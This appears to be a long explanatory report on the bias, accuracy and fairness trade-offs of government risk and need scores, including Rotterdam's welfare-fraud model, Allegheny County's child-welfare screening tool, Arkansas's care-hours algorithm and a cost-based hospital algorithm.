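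The government promised at least €30,000 to every parent whom the authority had wrongly accused of fraud. By mid-2021, some 42,000 parents had come forward and 19,000 had received the money, a total of at least €570 million. Paying the minimum to all 42,000 would cost €1.26 billion, not counting larger claims, payments to children or administration. The procedure was so complicated that some parents faced waiting years. Amnesty objected that the fixed payment did nothing specific for people who had suffered discrimination.

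In May 2026 a state commission warned that repairing the harm from government profiling can cost billions, a cost seldom included in estimates of what a fraud-detection system will save.

### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

The public still doesn't know exactly how the childcare model worked. Much more is known about a model that Rotterdam used from 2017 to 2021 to find violations among its about 30,000 welfare recipients. After nearly two years of requests, Lighthouse Reports obtained the model itself and the code that built it. The city refused to hand over the training data but accidentally disclosed it in the source code of some charts.

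Rotterdam's model was a *gradient boosting machine*, which combines many decision trees. A decision tree sorts people through a series of questions, such as whether they are female, and gives each person a number. The model had 500 trees, each with up to nine questions, and developers built each new tree to correct the errors of the ones before it. The model added up the numbers and converted the total into a risk score between 0 and 1. The city investigated the people with the highest scores, about 1,000 a year on average. Some had to send in bank statements. Investigators visited others at home and reportedly went through their laundry and counted toothbrushes.

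The model used 315 variables, including age, gender, neighbourhood, relationships, language skills and caseworkers' opinions, some of which were comments on a person's appearance. About 20 variables concerned language, which can act as a proxy for ethnicity even when a model has no ethnicity variable.

Developers trained the model on past investigations, which they had marked as "fraud" or "no fraud". The "fraud" mark covered accidental violations as well as deliberate ones. The past cases were also a poor sample of the city's recipients. Some came from random checks, but others from anonymous tips or "theme" investigations, in which the city might check every young man on welfare in a certain neighbourhood. The training data also included people whom earlier versions of the model had selected. About half of the training cases involved a violation, compared with about 21% in a random sample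 of recipients.

Lighthouse Reports explains how this could mislead a model even if no official was prejudiced. Suppose 10% of men and 10% of women break the rules. The city investigates 1,000 women because of tips, which are fairly reliable, and finds that 400 broke the rules. It also investigates 1,000 men in a neighbourhood sweep and finds that 100 did. In the training data, women look four times as likely as men to break the rules, so a model trained on that data will give women higher scores. If the city then investigates more women because of those scores, it will find more violations by women, and the next version of the model will seem to confirm the pattern.

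Other groups were almost absent from the training data. People under 27 made up about 7% of recipients, so a representative sample of the same size would have included about 880 of them, but the data had only 52. Age was still by far the most important variable in the model, and younger people got higher scores despite how little data there was about them.

### Who scored high

To measure the effect of a characteristic, the journalists made copies of the training data that differed only in that characteristic. For example, everyone was a man in one copy and a woman in another. They ran both copies through the model and counted how many people scored above the high-risk cut-off. Any difference between the counts had to come from the characteristic itself. They also compared the real groups in the unaltered data, where other differences between the groups could have contributed to a gap.

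| Comparison | Relative chance of a high-risk score | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Poor Dutch against good Dutch | 2.2 times | Changed copies |
| Financial difficulties against none | More than 2 times | Real groups |
| Women against men | 1.25 times | Changed copies |
| Migrant mother against single Dutch man | More than 5 times | Changed copies with several characteristics |

Parents were also overrepresented among the high scorers, though having a child made only a small difference by itself. Most of the gap came from characteristics that are more common among parents, such as having been in a relationship.

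These tests show who got high scores, but not whether the scores were wrong. Without the results of past investigations, the journalists could not check whether high-scoring women were more or less likely to have broken the rules than high-scoring men. Unequal selection rates are only one measure of unfairness, and different measures can conflict. Some of the copies also described unlikely people, such as a pensioner with a toddler.

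Even so, the model was not very accurate, so it would be hard to defend the gaps on grounds of accuracy. The city's evaluation found it only 50% better at detecting violations than choosing people at random. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher who examined the results for Lighthouse Reports, called it "essentially random guessing". Rotterdam's code included a test for unequal treatment of certain groups, but the city confirmed that nobody had used it.

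Rotterdam changed the model's variables four times and then suspended it in 2021, because the city's own assessments had found a bias it could not remove. The city accepted the journalists' overall findings and agreed that the language variables were an unacceptable stand-in for migrant background. Amsterdam later piloted its own model, Smart Check, which it had designed to avoid these problems.

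### Why most flags are wrong

Even a much better model flags mostly honest people when fraud is as rare as in the earlier example of 1,000 claimants. Suppose an agency receives 100,000 claims, 2% of them fraudulent, and its model flags 70% of the fraudulent claims and 10% of the honest ones.

2,000 fraudulent claims × 0.70 = 1,400 correct flags

98,000 honest claims × 0.10 = 9,800 false flags

The agency has flagged 11,200 claims, and only one in eight is fraudulent. The model has also missed 600 frauds.

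The harm from these false flags depends on how the agency responds to them. If an official spends ten minutes comparing a claim with a tax record and the family never notices, 9,800 unnecessary checks do little harm. If the agency instead suspends each family's €800 monthly benefit during a three-month review, it withholds about €23.5 million from honest families. The Dutch tax authority did suspend payments, so a false positive rate of 10% would have been terrible for its purposes.

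The same model looks much better beside the alternatives. This table assumes that an investigation always finds the truth.

| How the agency chooses | Claims checked | Frauds found | Honest claims checked | Checks per fraud found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 11,200 | 1,400 | 9,800 | 8 |
| At random | 11,200 | 224 | 10,976 | 50 |
| Everyone | 100,000 | 2,000 | 98,000 | 50 |

With the same number of investigators, using the model finds more than six times as many frauds as random selection, and slightly fewer honest people are investigated. Checking everyone would find the remaining 600 frauds but require almost nine times as many checks. This is the main argument for risk-based checks, and it is strong if the model is as good as the example assumes.

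Rotterdam's model was much less effective than the one in the example. If violations occur in 21% of cases, 1,000 random checks should find about 210, and a method that does 50% better should find about 315. The city would need about five random checks to find a violation, or about three with the model. The model saved fewer than two checks per violation, compared with 42 in the example, so Rotterdam lost very little when it stopped using the model.

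### Findings from other countries

Investigations elsewhere in Europe found similar patterns. In France, the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net obtained older versions of the code that the family benefits agency used to score recipients. It reported in 2023 that low income, unemployment and living in a poor neighbourhood all raised the score. The agency replied that the model was used to find overpayments, many of them honest mistakes, and that staff carried out the checks. In Sweden, journalists reported in 2024 that the social insurance agency's model wrongly flagged women, low earners and people with foreign backgrounds more often than others. The agency said its system was lawful and declined to give details that might help people evade it. Human rights researchers reported the same year that Denmark's benefits agency used models that included people's ties to other countries as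 a factor, which the agency defended as lawful. In Britain, an internal assessment released in 2024 found that a model for checking requests for advances of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, selected people at different rates depending on age, disability, marital status and nationality. The Department for Work and Pensions said using the model was still reasonable and proportionate, and that a person always made the final decision.

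The assurance that a person makes the decision offers less protection than it may seem to. In the Dutch childcare cases, the people who decided did not know why the model had chosen a family, and they had a target to meet.

### Should governments stop using these models?

After the childcare scandal, the Dutch government set up a commission on discrimination and racism, the Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme. In *Principes voor profilering*, published on 7 May 2026, the commission called on public bodies to halt their current and planned use of data-driven profiling and instead check people at random or check everyone. It repeated the call in its final report in June, according to Advalvas' *‘Stop met DUO-achtige opsporing van fraude’* (2026). One of the report's examples was DUO, the student finance agency, which checked students receiving grants for living away from home more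 often if they had a migrant background.

The commission gives several reasons. Models trained on past enforcement repeat its bias. People do not know that an agency has profiled them, so they cannot object. Agencies present profiling as a technical choice, although it means treating people as suspects without concrete suspicion. Parliament has seldom debated whether that is acceptable. The commission also found that there was often no evidence that profiling was effective, particularly compared with random checks. Agencies also cannot be relied on to identify their own dangerous systems. A 2025 study by Algorithm Audit found that the government had rated only 13 of its 370 registered algorithms as high-risk.

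Its most original argument is that when many agencies use such models, the same honest people can be investigated repeatedly. In the example above, each agency flags 10% of honest people. If two agencies' models flag people independently, about 1% of honest people will face both investigations, or 980 out of 98,000. If both models rely on the same characteristics, such as a poor neighbourhood and a low income, the number could rise to 9,800. Each agency might reasonably conclude that its own checks were proportionate, while the same families kept being investigated. For this reason the commission wants a central regulator to assess models before agencies use them, if the government decides to keep them. It also wants agencies to show in advance that a model is necessary and does not discriminate.

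The government has not yet given a full answer. On 8 June the interior minister, Pieter Heerma, urged public bodies to volunteer for a test of whether their own work discriminates, according to Nieuws.nl's *Heerma roept overheden op tot discriminatietoets* (2026). In a letter to parliament on 2 July, he put off the reply on profiling until the cabinet responded to the commission's final report, and gave no date (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2026). He promised a team to help agencies with the test for four years. He also expected a draft law extending the equal treatment act to government actions in general to be ready for consultation in the first half of 2027. The act now covers only some of them, including racial discrimination in social security. In October the ministry's *Voortgangsbrief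 discriminatie en racisme oktober 2026* still discussed the planning of the cabinet's response.

There is a reasonable case against stopping all use of these models. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that finding mistakes early helps recipients, because an overpayment that continues for years becomes a debt they cannot repay, and because some people are receiving too little. Random checks find mistakes more slowly when mistakes are rare. Checking everyone is practical only if each check is cheap, and cheap checks can go badly wrong, as they did when Australia compared people's reported incomes with an average. Officials who give up models may return to tips and theme investigations, which produced much of the bias in Rotterdam's data and led to the investigation of 6,047 Ghanaians.

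The commission's objection is more convincing when a model is only slightly better than chance or a flag alone can cost someone their income, and less convincing when fraud is rare, the model finds it several times as often as random checks do, and payments continue during the review. An agency can find out which situation it is in only if it keeps checking some people at random. Rotterdam did this and so learned that about 21% of its recipients had broken a rule and that its model was barely worth using.

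## Did the Allegheny screening tool improve child-welfare decisions?

Since August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used a risk score called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help decide which families to investigate for child neglect. Researchers have published much more about this tool than about Rotterdam's model, and their results are more favourable. After adopting the tool, the county investigated more of the families whose children were most likely to enter foster care, and the gap in how it treated Black and White families narrowed. However, the Allegheny studies mostly measure what officials did, not how children fared. The best evidence on children's safety comes from a randomised trial of a similar tool in Colorado.

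### From a phone call to a score

Teachers, doctors, relatives and others report concerns about children to a county office. The office receives 15,000 calls a year, many about a family's needs, such as housing, rather than abuse, according to the *Allegheny County Human Services Plan* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2025). State law requires the county to investigate allegations of abuse. The county can choose whether to investigate the rest, most of which allege neglect. The tool affects only these discretionary reports, which made up 85% of the sample in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026).

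A call screener reviews the allegation and the county's records on everyone in the household, then runs the tool, which scores each child from 1 to 20 based on past child-welfare reports, birth records, and the family's contact with the courts, the jail, and other county services. Race is not an input. The screener sees only the highest score in the household and recommends whether to investigate. A supervisor then reviews the recommendation.

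Special rules apply to the highest and lowest scores (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). If the score is 18 or more and a child under 16 lives in the home, the screener sees "high-risk protocol" instead of a number. The software then selects an investigation by default, and a supervisor has to approve any decision not to investigate. If the score is 12 or less and every child is at least seven, the default is not to investigate, but staff can still investigate without special approval. Investigators are not supposed to see the score.

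The county has changed the model several times. Developers built the first version from nearly 77,000 reports made between 2010 and 2014. It predicted whether a child would be removed from home and whether the county would receive further reports, but the county later dropped the second prediction because a family can be reported repeatedly without serious abuse. A second version, in late 2018, used a statistical method called LASSO, which discards predictors that add little. The county introduced the low-risk rule at the same time, and it at first covered only 4% of reports. Screeners have used a third version since July 2019. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' undated web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the tool as still in use, as did Rittenhouse and colleagues in July 2026.

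### What the score predicts

The score estimates how likely a court is to order a child's removal from home within two years if the county investigates, although the web page says it estimates how likely the child is to experience harm in that time. Removal is an imperfect proxy for harm. Courts sometimes remove children who would have been safe at home, and a child whose abuse nobody reports will never appear in the data as a removal. The county is also predicting the results of its own decisions. Sarah Morris, a Denver lawyer who works with an office that represents parents, told the ABA Journal that such a tool is "processing its own process" (*Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?*).

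Removal is still a better proxy for harm than another phone call, because it requires a judge. Some independent evidence also links scores of this kind to harm. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, found that children with higher scores on the Colorado tool later had more hospital visits of the kinds associated with abuse and neglect. The tool's developers had no access to the hospital records.

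The choice of inputs is harder to defend. Allegheny's records come from 21 sources, including publicly funded mental health and drug treatment. A parent who pays a private therapist leaves no record there, so two parents with the same illness can get different scores. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) summarises a 2023 paper by Gerchick and colleagues, who argued that the designers' choice of data reflects contestable values. Critics object that being in these databases is a better sign of poverty than of danger, so poor families attract more scrutiny. The designers answer that the records may make predictions more accurate.

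The Colorado tool casts some doubt on how much the treatment records help. It excluded disability and relied mostly on past contact with child protection, yet it was slightly more accurate. Given two randomly chosen children, one later removed from home and one not, the Colorado tool scores the removed child higher 76% of the time, compared with 72% for the Allegheny tool and 50% for guessing. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the Colorado developers had far more cases to learn from. But Allegheny County could rebuild its model without the treatment records and publish any loss in accuracy, which would show how much the records add in return for the extra scrutiny of poor families.

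### Did workers follow the score?

The county says that before the tool, screeners investigated almost half of the lowest-risk cases and turned away one in four of the highest-risk ones. This comparison judges screeners by the tool's own score, so it doesn't show that they were careless. They may have had good reason to investigate an alarming call about a family with a clean record, or to turn away a trivial call about a family with a long one.

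Screeners continued to rely on their own judgment after the tool was introduced in 2016. Chouldechova and colleagues described its development and early use in a 2018 paper. The county's review reports that these researchers asked screeners to rate each case for risk and for the threat to the child's safety. Screening decisions matched these ratings more closely than they matched the tool's score. Supervisors overrode about a quarter of the default investigations based on that score.

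*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that workers' decisions became more closely aligned with the risk of removal after the tool arrived. The paper could also test whether workers trusted the score too much, because a technical fault caused the software to show some wrong scores for part of the tool's first year. Decisions in those cases fitted the correct scores, which workers had not seen, better than the wrong ones on their screens. The workers had other ways to judge the family, since they had heard the allegation and could look at the underlying records.

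This is encouraging, but the fault was a fairly mild test of workers' judgment. It affected a small fraction of cases, and Rittenhouse and colleagues note that the wrong score was usually close to the right one. A worker who sees a 12 that should have been a 14 has little to correct. The study provides much less evidence about how workers would respond to a 19 for a family that should have had a 4.

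Interviews suggest that workers had trouble judging when to trust the tool. According to the county's review, Kawakami and colleagues found in 2022 that screeners did not know which data the score used or how much each item counted. Some reran the tool with slightly different information to see what changed. Some felt pressure to agree with it, or were reluctant to do the extra work that disagreeing required.

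Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The workers considered very high or very low scores but ignored middling ones. When they disagreed with a score, they said it gave too much weight to history and left out context. They seldom changed a decision to match the score. If workers generally behave like this, showing them a score may have little direct effect, and much of the tool's effect in Allegheny may come from the default for scores of 18 and above.

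### What changed after the county adopted it

Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince of Stanford University evaluated the tool twice for the county. In the first evaluation, in 2019, they looked for a break in existing trends over 17 months of use. The results suggested that investigations had become better targeted, especially for White children, but the evaluation had limited power to detect changes.

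The second evaluation, summarised in Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024), compared about 31,000 children from before the tool with about 20,000 from October 2019 to March 2021. The overall chance of an investigation rose by only two percentage points, but the county investigated fewer low-scoring children and substantially more high-scoring ones. Removals within six months of an investigation fell. They also fell slightly after reports of abuse, which the tool does not affect, though that change was not statistically significant. The summary does not report a test of whether the two declines differed. Most of the later period also overlapped with the COVID-19 pandemic. The evaluators tried to adjust for this, but it is still difficult to credit these changes to the tool.

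The studies disagree about what happened after investigations began. The second Stanford evaluation found that the share of investigations leading to an open case, which usually means continuing services or monitoring, fell by eight percentage points. A 2023 draft of *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, by Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, used data from 2010 to 2020 and found a rise of almost nine points. Differences in method probably explain much of the disagreement. The Stanford team's later period began three years after the tool was introduced, and case openings following abuse reports fell by a similar proportion, which suggests some other change in policy or practice. The county accepts that the evidence on this outcome is inconclusive, and the 2026 version of the Rittenhouse study does not analyse it.

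That version gives the clearest picture of errors. It counts a false negative when the county declined to investigate and then removed a child from the home within six months. These fell from about 15 to 12 per 1,000 discretionary reports among White families and from about 30 to 27 among Black families. Investigations that substantiated no allegation also fell, from 217 to 178 per 1,000 reports for White families and from 248 to 202 for Black families. The false negative figures are shares of all reports, so they do not show what proportion of children in danger the county missed.

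The results are less favourable for the families with the highest scores. The county missed fewer later removals among them but carried out more investigations that did not lead to a removal. Rittenhouse and colleagues think this trade-off is probably worthwhile, because leaving a child in serious danger is so harmful and because an investigation can bring a family help. Their judgment is reasonable, but the study did not measure how the investigations affected the families. Two of its three authors, Emily Putnam-Hornstein and Rhema Vaithianathan, disclose that they built the tool under contract with the county.

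### Racial gaps with and without workers

About 13.5% of the county's population is Black, but about half of all reports involve a Black child. Rittenhouse and colleagues measured how the gap between Black and White families changed after the county adopted the tool.

| Measure | Gap before (percentage points) | Estimated reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of investigation | 10.9 | 3.3 (31%) |
| Chance of investigation, with the same score and similar circumstances | 6.4 | 3.1 (48%) |
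| Chance of investigation, scores of 18 to 20 | 9.2 | 6.0 (65%) |
| Chance of removal within three months | 3.5 | 1.7 (48%) |

The result for removals comes from a comparison with abuse reports and is significant only at the 10% level. The overall gap in investigations fell sharply in the first year and then rebounded, but the reduction among families with the highest scores lasted. The default probably mattered here because it applied to these families whatever an individual screener thought.

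The county's 2024 review gives larger figures because it relied on the 2023 draft. For example, it cites a 73% reduction in the gap in removals. That estimate covered only families the county had investigated, while the newer figure of 48% covers all discretionary reports.

False negatives fell proportionally more among White families, which suggests that the county narrowed the gap partly by investigating more high-risk White families. A smaller gap therefore does not necessarily mean officials left more Black families alone. Someone worried about missed abuse would welcome the extra investigations, but someone who thinks the county investigates too many families might not.

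*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* reports that Cheng and colleagues found in 2022 that the tool's predictions were racially biased and that workers reduced the bias by overriding them. This seems to contradict Rittenhouse and colleagues, but the two studies make different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared workers using the tool with a hypothetical system in which it decided alone, while Rittenhouse and colleagues compared them with the same office before it had the tool. Both studies can be right if workers using the tool produce a smaller racial gap than either the workers or the tool would alone. The county has never let the tool decide alone, so the Rittenhouse comparison is more useful for judging whether adopting it was a good idea. Cheng's comparison suggests that the gap might widen if workers stopped overriding the tool.

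### Why a score cannot be fair by every measure

*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) reported that software used across the United States to predict future crime was biased against Black people. Researchers then argued about which errors a fair score should equalise between groups. Simple arithmetic usually prevents a score from equalising all of them.

The base rate, p, is the share of children who are in danger. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of those children the score misses, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of safe children it flags. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged children who are in danger.

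Among N children, pN are in danger, and the score correctly flags p × (1 − FNR) × N of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying these gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing by the (1 − p) × N safe children gives the false positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose that in each of two groups, half of the flags are correct and the score misses 40% of children in danger. If 10% of children in Group A are in danger, its false positive rate is 1/9 × 1 × 0.6, or 6.7%. If 20% of children in Group B are in danger, its rate is 1/4 × 1 × 0.6, or 15%. A safe child in Group B is more than twice as likely to be wrongly flagged, even though flags are equally likely to be correct in both groups. The table shows what would have to change to lower Group B's rate to 6.7%, with 1,000 children in each group.

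| | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags correct | Children in danger missed | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60 | 60 | 50% | 40 of 100 | 6.7% |
| Group B, same PPV and FNR as A | 120 | 120 | 50% | 80 of 200 | 15% |
| Group B, same FPR and FNR as A | 120 | 53 | 69% | 80 of 200 | 6.7% |
| Group B, same FPR and PPV as A | 53 | 53 | 50% | 147 of 200 | 6.7% |

The county would need a more accurate score for Group B to match both the false positive rate and the share of endangered children missed across the two groups, and a flag would then be stronger evidence against a Group B family than a Group A family. If the county instead matched the false positive rate and kept a flag equally strong evidence in both groups, it would have to miss 147 of the 200 endangered children in Group B. All three measures can be equal only if the base rates are equal or the score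 never flags a safe child.

The same limit applies to screeners who decide without software. They also have a false positive rate, a false negative rate and a share of investigations that turn out to be justified, and the same formula connects these measures. Removing the tool would not avoid the choice among them, and the formula does not determine which one matters most.

This result does not excuse every gap between groups. If Group B's false positive rate in the example were 25%, with the other two measures unchanged, the base rates would not explain it, and someone should check the figures. Agencies can also reduce errors for both groups at once, as Allegheny seems to have done.

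The formula also assumes that the base rate is correct. Suppose only 10% of children in Group B are in danger, but officials remove them and another 10% who would have been safe at home. A model trained on removals treats both kinds of child as positive cases. If it flags both kinds at the same rate, the records will still show that half of its 240 flags were correct and that its false positive rate was 15%. In reality, only 60 flags, or a quarter, are correct, and the model has flagged 180 of the 900 safe children, or 20%. A fairness audit that used the same records would not detect this error.

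Rittenhouse and colleagues cite research from Michigan in which reports about Black children were 55% more likely to end in foster care than reports about White children with the same potential for future maltreatment. They also cite research that attributes much of the national racial gap to real differences in risk, related to poverty. If both are true, the racial difference in base rates partly reflects risk and partly reflects biased decisions, and researchers cannot separate the two using Allegheny's removal records.

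### The Colorado trial

Grimon and Mills avoided this problem by using hospital records. They ran their trial from November 2020 to March 2022 in a large Colorado county, which Allegheny's review identifies as Larimer County. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. The software randomly assigned each household to have its scores shown to the team or hidden, and the household stayed in the same group if someone reported it again. The trial covered 4,681 children. Teams could ignore the scores, but they wrote them down in at least 73% of the cases where scores were available.

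Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions involving injuries, or about 13 per 100 children instead of 17. If the tool had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time (p = 0.068). A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit was 0.05 standard deviations lower in the same group (p = 0.046), just under the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

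This is good evidence by the standards of the field, but not overwhelming. All six kinds of visit became less common, though none of the declines was significant at the 5% level. The researchers chose the six measures in advance but not the way to combine them. Other ways of combining them gave similar results, the weakest with a p-value of 0.10. The most dramatic finding, a 60% fall in the share of children with extremely high levels of harm, came from an unplanned analysis. Visits in which doctors recorded maltreatment were too rare to show much.

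With the tool, the children that teams chose to investigate were more often in trouble. Investigators found injuries about five percentage points more often, up from 6% without the tool. The teams investigated about as many families as before and were no more likely to investigate children with high scores. Their notes more often mentioned siblings, custody and changes over time, and the benefits were greatest in complicated cases. Grimon and Mills suggest that because the score summarised the family's history, the teams could concentrate on whether the new allegation showed that something had changed.

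This differs from Allegheny, where the county did investigate more high-scoring families. The difference may be due to the rules, since the Colorado teams only received information and discussed it, while Allegheny's software also selects an investigation by default. The trial is therefore better evidence for giving a score to an experienced team than for Allegheny's default rule.

The trial's findings on race are weaker. Without the tool, Black children with below-average scores were 60 percentage points more likely to be investigated than other children with similar scores, while with it the rates were about the same. But the whole sample contained only 170 Black children, and some of the groups in this comparison may have had as few as 23. The tool also appeared to reduce differences in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income, but these reductions were not statistically significant. Earlier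 drafts reported a highly significant joint result because of an error in how a statistics program handled the data. The county's summary of the second Stanford evaluation still lists a significant reduction in the hospital gap, taken from an earlier version of the trial paper.

### The disability complaints

Robin Frank, a family lawyer in Pittsburgh, has complained to the US Department of Justice on behalf of parents with disabilities. Two of them are Andrew Hackney, who has lasting damage from a stroke, and Lauren Hackney, whose attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder can affect her memory. In 2021 they took their seven-month-old daughter to hospital, on a doctor's advice, because she was not eating enough. The county took the baby into custody, and the Hackneys were still trying to get her back about two years later.

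Frank told the ABA Journal that a caseworker had said, "The machine has labeled you as high-risk." The county says that investigators and caseworkers never see the score. If Frank's account is right, the safeguard meant to keep the score from influencing removals failed in this case. Even so, this does not show that the tool caused the removal, since a hospital's report about a dehydrated baby might well have led to an investigation anyway.

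Critics say the tool violates the Americans with Disabilities Act by treating disability as a risk factor. ABC 17 News reported that the tool had at times used data related to Supplemental Security Income, which pays benefits to people with disabilities. Putnam-Hornstein told the ABA Journal that parents' mental health and drug use are relevant to a child's safety, and that every child-welfare risk assessment she knows of considers them. According to Frank, the Justice Department opened an investigation in February 2023. The department declined to comment then and does not appear to have published an outcome since.

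The county generally defends the tool by saying that it only advises and that staff can always overrule it. The county's director of human services, Erin Dalton, argued that workers should not have to make some 15,000 such decisions a year with "incredibly imperfect information", according to NCJA's *Child Welfare and AI Debate Mirrors Criminal System's Struggle*. The county also cites an ethical review that found the tool appropriate, partly because it was more accurate than what came before.

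In 2022 Stapleton and colleagues held discussions with 35 people, including parents, lawyers and social workers, most of whom were critical of the tool. The county responded that their concerns did not seem justified and that the participants had not seen the evidence on racial gaps. That evidence is relevant to their complaint that the tool makes racism worse, but not to their objection that the county should give the money to families instead, which is a disagreement about what a child-welfare agency is for.

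## Can a score measure how much help a person needs?

The Allegheny tool predicts an event, so researchers can compare its scores with what courts later decided. A need score is harder to check, because no court or hospital records how much help a person needed. Agencies still use need scores because they have to divide a limited amount of care or housing among many people and want to treat similar people alike.

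### From a life to a number of hours

An agency goes through several steps to decide how much help a person gets, and it can lose information about their situation at each one. Suppose a woman with multiple sclerosis applies for help at home.

| Step | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Situation to questions | The form asks about washing and dressing but not about the nights, when she often falls |
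| Questions to answers | The assessor visits on a good day, or she is too embarrassed to say that she cannot reach the toilet in time |
| Answers to score | Poor balance and poor eyesight each add a point, although together they make it unsafe for her to live alone |
| Score to band | She scores one point too few for the next band and gets the same help as people who are much less disabled |
| Band to help | The hours attached to her band reflect the agency's budget, not what people in the band need |

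A score is *reliable* if two assessors who see the same person reach about the same result. It is *valid* if it reflects what it is supposed to measure, which here is need. A form that gave everybody 20 hours of help a week would be perfectly reliable but useless, because it would ignore differences in need. An experienced nurse might judge need well on average but still differ from a colleague by ten hours on the same person.

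Reliability is easier to test than validity. An agency can send two assessors to the same homes and compare their answers. To test validity, it needs separate evidence of need, such as whether people with a given score go without meals, have falls or end up in hospital.

### How Arkansas replaced its nurses' judgment

Arkansas pays for carers to help disabled and frail elderly people at home through Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes. Midpage (2017), a publisher of court case digests, says the state relied on nurses for about 17 years to set each disabled person's weekly hours of care, commonly up to 56. In January 2016 the state's Department of Human Services began using a classification system called Resource Utilization Groups (RUGs) to set the hours instead.

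Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices*, a guide for people whose care the state had cut, explains that nurses still asked more than 280 questions, but an algorithm used the answers to put each person into one of 23 groups. Each group had a fixed number of hours of care, which the nurse could not change. The department admitted in court documents that it had lost the data it used to set those hours, so nobody could check whether the hours had matched what people in each group needed.

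Seven recipients sued in January 2017, saying the new system had cut their hours by an average of 43%, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*. A cut of that size would reduce eight hours of help a day to about four and a half. Midpage reports that people had gone without food, stayed in soiled clothing, missed treatments and faced a greater risk of falling.

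The reported harms are better evidence that the new hours were wrong than the size of the cuts is, since the nurses might have been too generous. If a person sits in soiled clothing because no carer is there, the score has failed to measure that person's need, even if the software calculated the score consistently.

A judge temporarily barred the department from cutting the seven recipients' hours, and the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld the order in November 2017. In May 2018 the judge, Wendell Griffen, ordered the state to stop using the algorithm, which had set hours for about 8,000 people (Associated Press, 2018). When the department tried to bring it back with an emergency rule, Griffen suspended the rule and found the department in contempt of court (Associated Press, 2018). The May ruling was about public notice and did not decide whether 23 groups could measure need. According to the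 Arkansas Department of Human Services, the court found that the department's notice had not described the change in method.

The state could not go back to letting nurses decide the hours either. The federal agency that oversees Medicaid had approved the programme on the understanding that Arkansas would use an objective tool. One of its officials wrote that it "would not approve a subjective methodology such as professional discretion", the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. This requirement put reliability ahead of validity, and the tool improved reliability less than it seemed to. RUGs always gave the same hours for the same answers, but a nurse still recorded the answers, and two nurses might record them differently.

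A subcommittee of state legislators approved the rules, but its chairman, Kim Hammer, told disabled people who had come to object that RUGs "is not the system we want", according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. Arkansas switched to a different system in 2019. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by advocates who had fought RUGs, describes the replacement as less technically complex. The new system classed 30% of the people on the programme as ineligible for any care.

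Some disputes about whether a score is valid are about what counts as need. In another state, Nancy Enstrom's disabled daughter dropped to a lower funding tier after officials adopted an assessment called interRAI. Enstrom told News From The States that officials had said her daughter would be in the advanced tier if she did not live at home. Her disability would be the same anywhere, so the tier apparently depended on how much help she would lack without the state, and her mother was already providing much of the help she needed, unpaid. An agency has to decide whether family care reduces a person's need before anyone can test whether its score is valid.

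### Spending in place of illness

The best-known study of a score that fails to measure need concerns the hospital algorithm mentioned earlier, which selected patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital's programme gave patients with complex illnesses extra appointments and more attention from nurses. Software automatically picked out patients at or above the 97th percentile of the score and referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

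The researchers compared these scores with the patients' diagnoses, laboratory tests and costs in the following year. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia than White patients with the same scores.

The algorithm did not use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 and White patients $34,059. But hospitals and insurers spent $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so even a perfect forecast of spending would have made Black patients look healthier than they were. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, distrust and doctors' treatment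 of Black patients all contributed to this spending gap.

Two estimates show how much the choice of patients could change.

| Change | Black share of selected patients before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Swap healthier White patients above the cut-off for sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin are equally ill | 17.7% | 46.5% |
| Train a new model to predict active chronic conditions instead of total costs | 14.1% | 26.7% |

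The rise to 46.5%, the figure people usually quote, comes from a simulation that used the patients' actual illnesses, and it measures how biased the selection was. A hospital choosing patients in advance cannot know what illnesses they will have next year, so the rise to 26.7% is a better guide to what a new model could achieve. The patients selected by the model that produced the 26.7% figure accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for those chosen by a cost model. A hospital that mainly wanted to save money would therefore be less well served by the first model.

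The doctors corrected very little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if the doctors had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, and 29.2% if they had chosen the patients with the worst predicted health.

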